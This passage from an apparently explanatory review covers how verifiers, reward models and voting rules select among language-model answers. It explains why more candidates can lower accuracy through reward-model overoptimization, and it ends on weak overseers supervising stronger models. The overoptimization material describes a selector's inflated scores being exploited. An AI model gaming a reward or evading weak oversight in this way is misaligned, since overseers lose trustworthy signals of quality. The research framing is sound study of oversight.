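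Verifiers also rejected correct solutions, especially to hard problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so their mistakes led them to reject correct solutions. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of these rejections on hard problems.

A verifier's own solving ability therefore mattered, but how much depended on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were steadily better verifiers. On hard problems, the average of the true positive and true negative rates levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and hardly rose in the other subjects. On easy problems, it rose quickly only among verifiers that could already solve about 90% of them.

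These patterns explain when a small verifier can replace a large one. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o by measuring how much each raised the share of correct answers among those it accepted. Their gains were closest on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators, but in those cases neither raised that share by more than about 10 percentage points. Both could recognise correct answers to easy problems, which left GPT-4o little room to do better. On hard problems GPT-4o was barely better than the small model at judging answers, and both missed most of the mistakes that strong generators made.

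The largest gains came from pairing a strong verifier with a weak or mid-level generator. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Across whole subjects, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

### When should a verdict overturn the vote?

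A selector that replaces a majority answer needs better evidence than one that replaces a random sample, because the vote is already informative. Agrawal and colleagues work out how much better. Let ρ(v) be the odds that an answer with v votes is correct. If the selector accepts a less popular answer, that answer's odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Overturning the vote is worthwhile only if

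Λ > ρ(votes for the majority answer) / ρ(votes for the challenger)

These odds are estimated from GSM8K problems with four samples each. Answers with one vote were correct 9.7% of the time, those with two votes 51.1%, and those with three votes 77.8%. Preferring a one-vote answer to a three-vote answer therefore requires a likelihood ratio above 32.4. When the votes split 2–1–1, preferring a one-vote answer to the two-vote answer requires a ratio above 9.7. In a tie, any ratio above 1 is enough.

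The small models that lost 2.2 to 3.3 points by checking their own samples fell far short of this. Their acceptances had a likelihood ratio of 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, too low to justify overturning any vote that was not tied. The outside checker that gained 3.5 to 5.9 points, gpt-oss-120b, had ratios of 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the votes it overturned were ties or close splits, where the required ratio was much lower.

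The model sometimes failed even when it had found the relevant information. In one problem, a girl earned $4 for each time she mowed the lawn after the first four times. The model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that counted $4 for every mowing.

Self-checking looks worse here than it would in many papers because the baseline is the vote rather than a single sample. Compared with a single sample, the self-checking models showed no net change on GSM8K and gained 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 1.3 on JEEBench.

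The instructions for reaching a verdict also made a large difference. In the results above, the checker had to quote each fact a solution relied on and confirm each condition its method required. It accepted at most 5.2% of wrong candidates, but it also accepted only 25% of correct ones on JEEBench, compared with 87% on GSM8K. When the same checker could reason freely, its gain over the vote on JEEBench rose from 3.5 to 12.7 points.

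These results don't show that a weak selector can overturn a vote. The generators had 4 to 12 billion parameters, while the selector, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion, although it uses only about 5 billion for each token. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well it solves the original problems alone, so giving it the questions directly might have worked better than using it as a selector. It had also helped validate the altered problems that make up half of each test set. On the unaltered half, its gains with the structured format were 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

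### Choosing or solving again

A selector that reads the question can also answer it on its own, so its success may depend little on the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* separates answering from choosing by also asking each selector the same questions without the candidates. The table covers six selectors on the set of video questions where a single sample was right 55.6% of the time and the majority vote was right 58.9% of the time.

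| Selector | Right on its own | Points gained from seeing the candidates | Points above or below the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, also the generator | 27.7% | +28.7 | about 0 |
| Phi-3.5-V | 32.5% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | +17.6 | below |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | +10.9 | below |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The columns do not always add up exactly, because each comparison uses only questions that both methods answered. Qwen's 27.7% understates its ability, since it got 55.6% when it saw more frames and reasoned at length.

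The worst solvers gained the most from seeing the candidates because they started lowest. A selector that could answer no questions alone and picked a candidate at random would gain 55.6 points on this measure without improving the generator's output. The last column shows whether a selector is worth using, since this measure shows only how much seeing the candidates helps it.

A selector can beat the vote and still be less accurate than it would be if it answered the questions itself. On TempCompass, another set of video questions, Muse Spark beat the vote by 7.9 points when it chose from the generator's answers. It was another 1.1 points more accurate when it answered without them, so the generator's eight samples did not help.

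Weak selectors may also use cues unrelated to the question. On EgoSchema, a five-option test where A was correct 20.2% of the time, Phi-3.5-V chose A up to 8 percentage points too often, while every more capable selector stayed within 1.4 points of the right frequency. The bias was concentrated in replies that were only a letter. The bias made Phi's choices worse but does not explain the whole deficit, because Phi also did worse than the vote when it used the requested answer format.

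### Combining many weak judges

Combining weak selectors can produce a stronger one, but a simple average gives bad selectors as much influence as good ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that averaging the ten top-ranked reward models on a public leaderboard gave 69.1% on their four benchmarks, hardly better than the 68.4% for a single sample. Their system, Weaver, estimates how reliable each of its 33 selectors is and weights them accordingly.

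It does this almost without labelled answers, by looking at how often the judges agree. Suppose a share π of the candidates is correct, and let J be a judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If two judges make independent errors, the covariance between their verdicts is

c₁₂ = π(1 − π)J₁J₂

Three judges give three such equations, which is enough to find each J. For the first judge,

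J₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / (c₂₃π(1 − π))

For example, with π = 0.5 and covariances of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02, J₁ is 0.6, assuming the judge does better than chance. The judge's overall acceptance rate then determines its two error rates. Weaver solves the equations for all its judges together and estimates π from labels for about 1% of the questions. To score a candidate, it starts with the odds that an average candidate is correct. It then multiplies them by τ/f for each judge that accepts the candidate and by (1 − τ)/(1 − f) for each judge that rejects it.

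Weaver scored 87.7% on the four benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for majority voting and 91.9% for the oracle. This closed 82% of the gap between a single sample and the oracle. In a smaller version, judges with at most 8 billion parameters chose among answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Weaver scored 70.0% there, compared with 57.2% for majority voting, and came close to the score for majority voting with the 70-billion-parameter model.

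Weaver's main weakness is that it assumes judges make independent errors. If several judges accept the same wrong answer, Weaver treats their agreement as a sign of reliability. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. They also fitted separate models to questions grouped by the share of correct answers. That share would be unknown in real use, so any improvement from the grouping might be hard to reproduce.

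The 400-million-parameter selector described earlier learned to imitate Weaver's scores and adds only 0.57% to the computation needed to generate the answers. The researchers trained it on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so these results do not show whether it would work on a different kind of question.

### Asking one small model many times

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) used one small model, GPT-5.4 nano, as both generator and selector. It wrote eight patches for each of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. It then judged each patch five times and dropped those that never got a favourable verdict. Finally, it compared every pair of remaining patches in both orders, and a patch won only if the model preferred it both times. The system returned the patch with the most wins.

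One attempt solved 67.0% of the issues, the selected patch solved 76.4%, and the oracle reached 79.0%. The 67.0% comes from a separate run. A random patch from the actual candidate lists solved 68.4%, so the selector closed about 75% of the gap between random choice and the oracle.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that repetition can make even a slight preference for correct candidates reliable. If a selector prefers the correct candidate in a pair with probability ½ + σ, the majority of r independent comparisons of the same pair is wrong with probability at most exp(−2rσ²). A selector that is right 60% of the time would need about 65 comparisons to cut its error to 5%. The advantage has to hold on every pair, because repetition cannot remove an error the selector makes every time.

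In practice, repetition added little. One comparison per pair gave 75.5% and three gave 76.2%, and many more brought no clear improvement.

It mattered more whether the selector compared candidates or scored them one by one. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B chose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-1.5B. When it scored the solutions separately, 93% of the sets had a tie for the highest score, and its accuracy was 62.8%, below the 66.9% from voting. Comparing the solutions in pairs raised its accuracy to 75.5%.

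Giving the selector more information can also make up for its limited ability. On a fixed set of patches from Qwen3.6-27B, the selector recovered 24% of the headroom without the surrounding code and 40% when it could read that code.

The method worked less well for some generators. On patches from Gemma-4-31B, pairwise comparison recovered only 27% of the headroom and solved 61.0% of the issues, while choosing the shortest patch solved 62.8%. Choosing the shortest patch is a bad general rule, though, because on patches from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B it solved 29.4%, compared with 53.8% for a random pick.

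A small selector saves more compute when judging uses a larger share of the tokens. Judging took 2.8% of the tokens in the software experiment, where writing each patch was a long process, and 98% in the mathematics experiments.

### Which of these selectors were really weak?

Many of the best results come from selectors that were at least as strong as the generator in some important way.

| Selector | Generator | Smaller? | Worse at solving? | One sample → after selection |
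|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM verifier, 125M | 1.3B model | Yes | Yes | 68.2% → 71.7% |
| TinyGSM verifier, 350M | 1.3B model | Yes | Yes | 68.2% → 78.3% |
| Phi-3.5-V | Qwen3.5-27B | Yes | Yes | 55.6% → 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.5-27B | Not public | Slightly, with half the frames | 55.6% → 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | Possibly not, as it is newer | 48.8% → 71.2% (MATH) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Itself | Same | Same | 67.0% → 76.4% |
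| Weaver's 33 judges | Llama 3.3 70B | No, up to 72B each | Varies | 68.4% → 87.7% |
| Weaver's 400M imitator | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Cannot write answers | About 98% of Weaver's accuracy |
| gpt-oss-120b | Models of 4B to 12B | No | Probably not | 85.1% → 93.5% (GSM8K) |

Only the first three selectors were both clearly smaller than the generator and clearly worse at the task. The two from TinyGSM were trained on thousands of labelled solutions to similar problems and improved the output, while Phi-3.5-V had no such training and made it worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter selector that Toshniwal and colleagues trained on competition mathematics also chose much better after training. These are few cases, but they suggest that a selector can be very small if it is trained on enough labelled candidates from the same task.

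### Is the selector's own ability a ceiling?

The precision formula does not include the selector's solve rate, so it does not limit a system to the accuracy its selector could reach alone. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and a selector that could solve only half of the problems accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Acceptance triples the odds that an answer is correct, from 1.5 to 4.5, so with enough samples the system is right about 82% of the time, more often than either model alone.

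In TinyGSM, the 1.3B generator was right 68.2% of the time, and the 350M model from which the verifier was built was right 65.9% of the time. With the verifier selecting among the generator's answers, accuracy rose to 78.3%, slightly above the 77.4% scored by GPT-3.5, which had written all of the generator's synthetic training problems. However, the verifier also drew on the answer key to the real training problems, which GPT-3.5 had not supplied.

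GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.5-27B also did better together on the video questions than either did alone, with no special training for the selector. The two models were given different numbers of frames and came from different developers, so they probably made different mistakes.

The ceiling can be real if the selector chooses by solving the problem and looking for its own answer in the list. Suppose every list contains the correct answer and the selector solves a share s of the problems. When its own answer is wrong, that wrong answer is also in the list with probability m, and the selector picks it. Otherwise it finds no match and picks at random, which gives a correct answer with probability p. If the two models find different problems hard, the system's accuracy is

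s + (1 − s)(1 − m)p

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the system's accuracy is 80% if the selector's wrong answers never appear in the list, 74% if they appear a fifth of the time, and 50% if they always appear. In the last case, the system is as accurate as the selector and less accurate than the generator. Multiple-choice questions come close to this case because there are few possible wrong answers. A model that checks its own samples also comes close, because it is likely to make the same mistakes when checking as when answering.

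A selector can therefore rerank better than its own solve rate suggests if it recognises good answers that it could not have produced, or if its mistakes rarely coincide with the generator's. Otherwise, its solve rate is a fair guide to how well it can rerank.

### Where checking is easier than solving

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes factual, computational and aesthetic tasks because checking can be easier for a different reason in each.

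Some computational tasks have answers that are slow to find but quick to check. Finding the factors of 3,599 takes some searching, but multiplying 59 by 61 confirms them at once. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems have this property, though proving it in general would settle the open question of P versus NP. A selector that can run such a check needs hardly any other ability. In a block-stacking planning experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, a simple plan checker and their whole system of model judges both scored 99.0%.

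Most word problems have no such test. To check that a trip took 42 minutes, a verifier usually has to work through much of the same reasoning as the solver, which is why its mistakes cause so many wrongful rejections. Unfinished work can be even harder to judge. A completed sudoku is easy to check, but deciding whether a half-filled grid can still be completed may be as hard as solving it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove more generally that a fast test for finished answers does not guarantee a fast way to tell whether a partial answer can be completed correctly.

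For factual questions, a selector has to recognise the answer rather than recall it. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to confirm or reject a proposed answer before they could supply the answer themselves. During further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to recall the invented facts much faster than the ability to recognise them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real information. They could both recall and recognise widely reported facts, such as recent share prices, but their recall of winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage, never caught up with their recognition.

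A selector could exploit this gap by recognising a fact it cannot recall, but the advantage can disappear when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both as correct. A selector in this state would have no basis for choosing between the two. A majority vote among the same model's answers would probably do better, because the model had stopped producing the old one.

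Aesthetic judgement is the hardest case to measure. Many people can recognise excellent prose they could not write, and Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own. But good prose has no answer key, so it is difficult to show that a selector's preference reflects quality.

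## Why can more candidates make the result worse?

Researchers have measured accuracy falling as candidates are added, usually because the selector returns the candidate with the highest score. The winning score tends to rise as the list grows, and accuracy falls if very high scores are less reliable than lower ones. With a selector that instead accepts or rejects each candidate at fixed error rates, accuracy levels off but never falls as candidates are added.

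### Returning the highest score

Iyengar derives the exact accuracy of this rule. Sort the possible scores into bands from lowest to highest. Let c_b be the probability that a candidate is right and falls in band b, and let r_b be the probability that it falls in band b at all. Let R_b be the probability that it falls in band b or a lower one. The highest band containing any of the N candidates is then b with probability R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N. The system picks at random within that band and is right with probability c_b/r_b, so its accuracy is

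P_N = Σ (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) · c_b/r_b

where the sum runs over the bands. Here is an example with three bands:

| Score band | Right | Wrong | All candidates | Accuracy within the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | 60% | 17% |
| Middle | 29% | 9% | 38% | 76% |
| Top | 1% | 1% | 2% | 50% |

With ten candidates, all ten fall in the low band 0.6% of the time. The highest occupied band is the middle one 81.1% of the time and the top one 18.3%. The accuracy is 0.006 × 0.17 + 0.811 × 0.76 + 0.183 × 0.50, or about 71%. The next table compares this rule with a selector that uses the same scores but picks at random among all candidates in the middle and top bands, or picks any candidate if all are in the low band.

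| Candidates | Highest score | Random pick from middle and top bands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 71% | 75% |
| 30 | 64% | 75% |
| 100 | 53% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 75% |

With the first selector, accuracy rises until N = 8 and then falls towards 50%, the accuracy of the top band alone. With the second, accuracy levels off at the average for everything the selector accepts.

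An ordinary test of the selector would probably not reveal the problem. In this example, a right candidate outscores a wrong one 79% of the time, counting ties as half. If every candidate in the top band were right, that figure would rise only to 81%, but top-score accuracy with 100 candidates would rise from 53% to 97%.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the same effect without bands. They replace each score with its rank u among all the answers the generator could give to that prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The rank of the highest-scoring of N candidates has density N·u^(N−1). With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of ranks almost half the time. They prove that accuracy can fall as N grows only if average quality falls over some range of ranks, and that accuracy changes direction no more often as N grows than average quality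 does as rank rises.

With N candidates, a fault confined to the top fraction δ of the selector's ranks changes accuracy by at most Nδ. A fault in the top 0.1% lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point with ten candidates, but it can decide most outcomes with several thousand. A test on short lists therefore cannot rule out a decline on longer ones.

### Declines that researchers have measured

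In their first experiments with trained verifiers, Cobbe and colleagues found that the accuracy of their 6-billion-parameter verifier on grade-school problems rose until there were 400 candidates per problem, then began to fall. They suggested that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a controlled setting. They treated a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true standard of quality and used its labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a small model and scored the choices with the gold model. As they selected from more candidates, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

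To compare different amounts of selection, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the generator's own. For best-of-N it is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)), the logarithm of how much more often selection returns an answer of rank u than the generator does. It assumes that no two candidates have the same score. The divergence is 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. With d = √KL, the gold score's change from its starting value followed

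R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The αd term grows roughly like √(ln N), as in the simple formula for graded quality, and the βd² term is the price of the selector's errors. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, which means four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 10 candidates, half of the gain is gone by about 160 and all of it by about 740.

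Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. A larger generator produced better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence as with a smaller one. By this measure, a stronger generator does not make it safe to use a longer list with the same selector.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model gives a similar curve, with d(α − β ln d) in place of d(α − βd). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that this second curve also fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

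Later experiments confirm that declines happen but suggest that they are not inevitable. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used reward models to choose among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the generator alone. With three other reward models, of 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, accuracy was still 4% to 13% higher than the generator's.

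Gui and colleagues looked for declines in a much wider set of public data, with 32 answers per prompt from four generators on five tasks. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. They found no statistically supported decline with any reward model that was given both the question and the answer.

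When one reward model, Tulu, scored MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at four candidates and fell by 6.0 points by 256. Accuracy did not fall significantly when Gui and colleagues kept a place for the question in the input but masked its text. The missing information alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the unfamiliar format probably contributed.

These newer results are consistent with Cobbe and colleagues, who found a decline only after 400 candidates. They suggest that levelling off is more common than decline at practical list lengths. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 sets of scored answers. The median accuracy curve was within about three percentage points of its peak by ten candidates.

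### When a wrong answer is worse than none

Extra attempts can also do harm while accuracy is still rising, if returning a wrong answer is worse than returning none. Stroebl and colleagues studied this with a system that writes up to K programs and stops at the first one that passes the unit tests. A correct program scores 1, a wrong program that passes the tests gets a negative score, and returning nothing scores 0. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the programs. When a wrong program scored −4, the best K was five or less for all four models in their main comparison.

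The problems that reach later attempts are harder, although the generator's chance of solving any given problem stays the same. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a cost model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each attempt at a hard problem therefore has a 13% chance of producing a correct program that is accepted and a 22% chance of producing a wrong one that is accepted.

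After two rejections, 97% of the remaining problems are hard. With these settings, the best number of attempts is three if the penalty for a wrong program is 0.7, two if it is 1, one if it is 2, and zero if it is 10.

The cost model has only two levels of difficulty, and real models vary more. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of returned programs that were wrong rose steeply with K. For the Code Llama and Command models, it rose more gradually, and the best K was much higher, especially when the penalty for mistakes was small.

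The right penalty for a wrong program depends on what happens to the output. One of the wrong programs was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers. A bug like that can do a lot of damage if nobody reviews the code. If someone will test the program thoroughly anyway, a wrong program is little worse than none, and further attempts are worthwhile.

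### Which scoring errors cause a decline?

The accuracy that top-score selection eventually reaches as candidates are added depends on how much more likely right answers are than wrong ones to get very high scores. Suppose the generator is right 40% of the time, and each answer scores 1 if right or 0 if wrong, plus a random error from the same distribution in both cases. The table shows three error distributions.

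| Distribution of the errors | Likelihood ratio at high scores | Accuracy with unlimited candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 12 at a score of 3, 33 at a score of 4, rising without limit | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 at every score above 1 | 64% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.5 at a score of 10, 1.04 at a score of 100, approaching 1 | 40% |

If the selector's errors are normally distributed, an extreme score is strong evidence of a right answer, because a wrong answer would need a much less likely error to reach it. A Laplace distribution falls off more slowly, so high scores all give the same moderate evidence, and accuracy levels off as candidates are added. Student's t distribution has *heavy tails*, meaning huge errors are not especially rare. A huge score then almost always comes from a huge error, which right and wrong answers are about equally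 likely to have. As candidates are added, accuracy therefore rises at first, then falls back to what the generator achieves alone.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any bounded measure of quality, if errors are independent of quality. A stronger correlation between score and quality delays the decline but does not prevent it. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, accuracy declined at all six correlations they tried when errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the distribution is close to normal, accuracy never fell, although in theory it would with enough candidates.

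Real errors probably do depend on quality, and then even normal distributions can cause a decline. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, let right and wrong answers have normally distributed scores with different means μ and standard deviations σ. Accuracy rises at first and later falls if right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

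N* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, N* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, N* is about 3,000, which is more candidates than most systems would ever use. N* is only a rough guide to where the decline begins, but a small change in the selector can move that point a long way.

Yano and colleagues also show that accuracy improves from one candidate to two exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. Many tests of reward models measure this pairwise accuracy, but it does not determine how well a selector does on long lists. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, a selector had a rank accuracy of 0.83, but the quality of its chosen answers still fell as candidates were added because it made larger errors on worse answers. In the most severe case, the chosen answers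 were worse than random picks.

### How a small average error can do so much damage

Suppose a selector scores every answer correctly except for one in 1,000, which is worthless but gets the highest possible score. On a random sample of answers, this selector looks almost perfect. But it returns one of the worthless answers 1% of the time when it chooses from ten candidates, and 63% of the time when it chooses from 1,000.

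Huang and colleagues develop this into a theory of what selection can guarantee. They measure the selector's error by ε², the squared difference between its score and an answer's true quality, averaged over the generator's own answers. They measure performance by *regret*, how much worse the returned answer is, on average, than an answer from some better target distribution.

Their theory uses "coverage" in a different sense from the share of questions with a right answer in the list. Let π(y) be the probability that the generator gives answer y, and π*(y) the probability under the target. The coverage coefficient is

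C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y drawn from the target

A low C means the generator often produces the kind of answer the target contains. If the target consists of the generator's right answers in their usual proportions, C = 1/p, where p is the chance that a single sample is right, so a generator that is right 1% of the time has C = 100.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method using only these samples, scores and probabilities can guarantee a regret below ¼√(Cε²) when C is at least 16. The selector's errors may all fall on the target's answers. If those answers make up 1/C of the generator's output, the average squared error on them can be C times the overall average. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many candidates the system draws.

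For best-of-N, they prove that regret is at most a constant times

C·ln(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²)

when quality runs from 0 to 1 and N is large enough compared with C. The first term falls as the list grows, because it becomes more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because choosing the best of N can make any particular answer up to N times as likely as it was under the generator, including answers with badly inflated scores. They also construct cases in which the regret really does grow like √(Nε²), so this term is not just a weakness of the proof.

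The best N balances the two terms and gives a regret of about (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. That can be much worse than the theoretical limit of about (Cε²)^(1/2). If Cε² is 0.0001, for example, the regret is about 0.046 and the limit is about 0.01. Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which controls both how widely it searches and how heavily it relies on the highest scores.

These are worst-case results. The problem is easier when answers are simply right or wrong, and best-of-N can then come close to the limit if N is chosen well. Mukherjee and colleagues find that, with accept-or-reject verdicts, the shortfall eventually levels off as the target moves further from the generator.

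### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues propose a method, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the two roles of N. A second setting, β, controls how much the system trusts high scores. It works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over the candidates equals β.
3. Go through a set of candidates in order. Reject any with a score below λ, and accept each of the others with probability (score − λ)/(maximum possible score − λ).
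4. Return the first candidate accepted. If there is none, return one spare sample.

In theory, step 3 uses fresh candidates, but Huang and colleagues reused the ones from step 1 in their experiments. The method favours high-scoring answers but does not always return the highest-scoring one. It can make an answer at most (maximum score − λ)/β times as likely as under the generator. This limit does not grow with N, so drawing more candidates cannot keep increasing the influence of a rare scoring error.

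If the bands in the three-band example have scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 and β is 0.1, the threshold is 0.465. The system rejects every candidate in the low band and accepts 44% of those in the middle band and all of those in the top band. With a long list, 89% of the answers it returns come from the middle band and accuracy is 73.5%, compared with 50% when it always chooses the highest-scoring candidate.

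The result depends on β. With β = 0.01, the system gives high scores too much weight and accuracy falls to 60%. A very large β would make the selection little better than random. Huang and colleagues prove that the ideal value reduces regret to the order of the theoretical limit, but calculating it requires C and ε, which are usually unknown.

The table compares the two methods on Phi-3-Mini's answers. Each entry gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the generator alone, with best-of-N first and the pessimistic method second. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates, and the pessimistic method used the best β found.

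| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

The pessimistic method clearly removed the loss from the weakest reward model on GSM8K. Most of the other differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but not N. They suspect the gap is small because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong.

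*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same principle to a single reward model without retraining it. It also cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces but does not eliminate this kind of failure.

### How many candidates, and how to choose among them

The simplest protection is to limit N. This saves computation but gives up any gains from a longer list. Other methods keep the long list and rely less on its single highest score. The next table shows how they perform on the three-band example and on a second version in which every candidate in the top band is right.

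| Rule | Top band half right | Top band all right |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score of 100 | 53% | 97% |
| Highest score of 8 | 71% | 79% |
| Random pick from the middle and top bands, 100 candidates | 75% | 78% |
| Pessimistic selection with β = 0.1, long list | 73.5% | 79% |
| Vote among the 5 highest scores of 100 | 77–96% | 97–100% |

A score threshold prevents the decline, but it treats barely acceptable and outstanding candidates alike. When the highest scores are reliable, ignoring this difference loses almost 20 points. Someone also has to choose the threshold and decide what the system should do if no candidate reaches it.

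Cobbe and colleagues tried majority voting among the highest-scored solutions. Voting among the top three to five worked best with 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 with 3,200. This requires no extra model calls, but like any majority vote, it works only when answers can match exactly.

The ranges in the table show how much a vote depends on whether the wrong answers agree. The lower figures assume that all wrong answers are the same, and the higher figures assume that they are all different. If they are all the same, a majority vote over all 100 candidates would almost always fail, because 60% of the candidates are wrong. Filtering the candidates by score before voting makes failure much less likely.

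Choosing well among these rules requires labelled examples from the same task. A pilot with eight answers to each of 100 questions gives 800 candidates, but a top band containing 2% of answers would include only about 16 of them. The estimate of that band's accuracy would be uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way. The pilot would be enough to distinguish a top band that is half right from one that is always right, but it might not show that the top band is less accurate than the middle one, which causes the decline. Iyengar fitted the band formula to pilot data and found that it predicted top-score accuracy on longer lists no better than an ordinary fitted curve.

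Gui and colleagues use labelled data more directly. They take half of the labelled prompts and check whether the four highest-scored candidates are worse than the average candidate. If so, they use that half to choose a cap on N and test it on the other half. The check predicts fairly well where a cap will help, but no better than ordinary rank accuracy does.

Picking the best N from a measured accuracy curve also favours values of N that scored high by chance. Sampling 64 answers to each of 100 questions gives 6,400 answers, enough to estimate accuracy for every N up to 64. But Sarkar and Baichoo calculate that a standard method would need 192,000 answers to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every point on the curve is within about three percentage points of its true value. Their own method took 79,133 on a new set of questions.

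Tracing the whole curve for one question requires labelling only the answers that score higher than every earlier answer, because the selector never picks any other. Among 64 answers in random order, there are about five of these on average.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean contains the right answers, and stops sampling when N reaches the estimated turning point. The rule takes almost no computation. However, its assumption may be false on exactly the questions where the selector gives wrong answers high scores.

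## Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger model by choosing among its outputs?

People who rely on a model for work they cannot do themselves will struggle to write examples for it to copy, but they may still recognise good work. A person, or a smaller model that people already trust, could then oversee the stronger model by choosing among its answers, without retraining it.

The appeal of this approach depends on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Jan Leike roughly estimates the difference in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. In OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, hired workers could judge answers from models with about 100 to 1,000 times more pretraining compute than models whose answers they could match with their own. This estimate is for typical requests from InstructGPT's users and may be much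 too high for work that takes an expert to check.

### Choosing outputs or training on weak labels

The main alternative is to train the strong model on a weak supervisor's judgements and hope that it ends up better than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with small models standing in for people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

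PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

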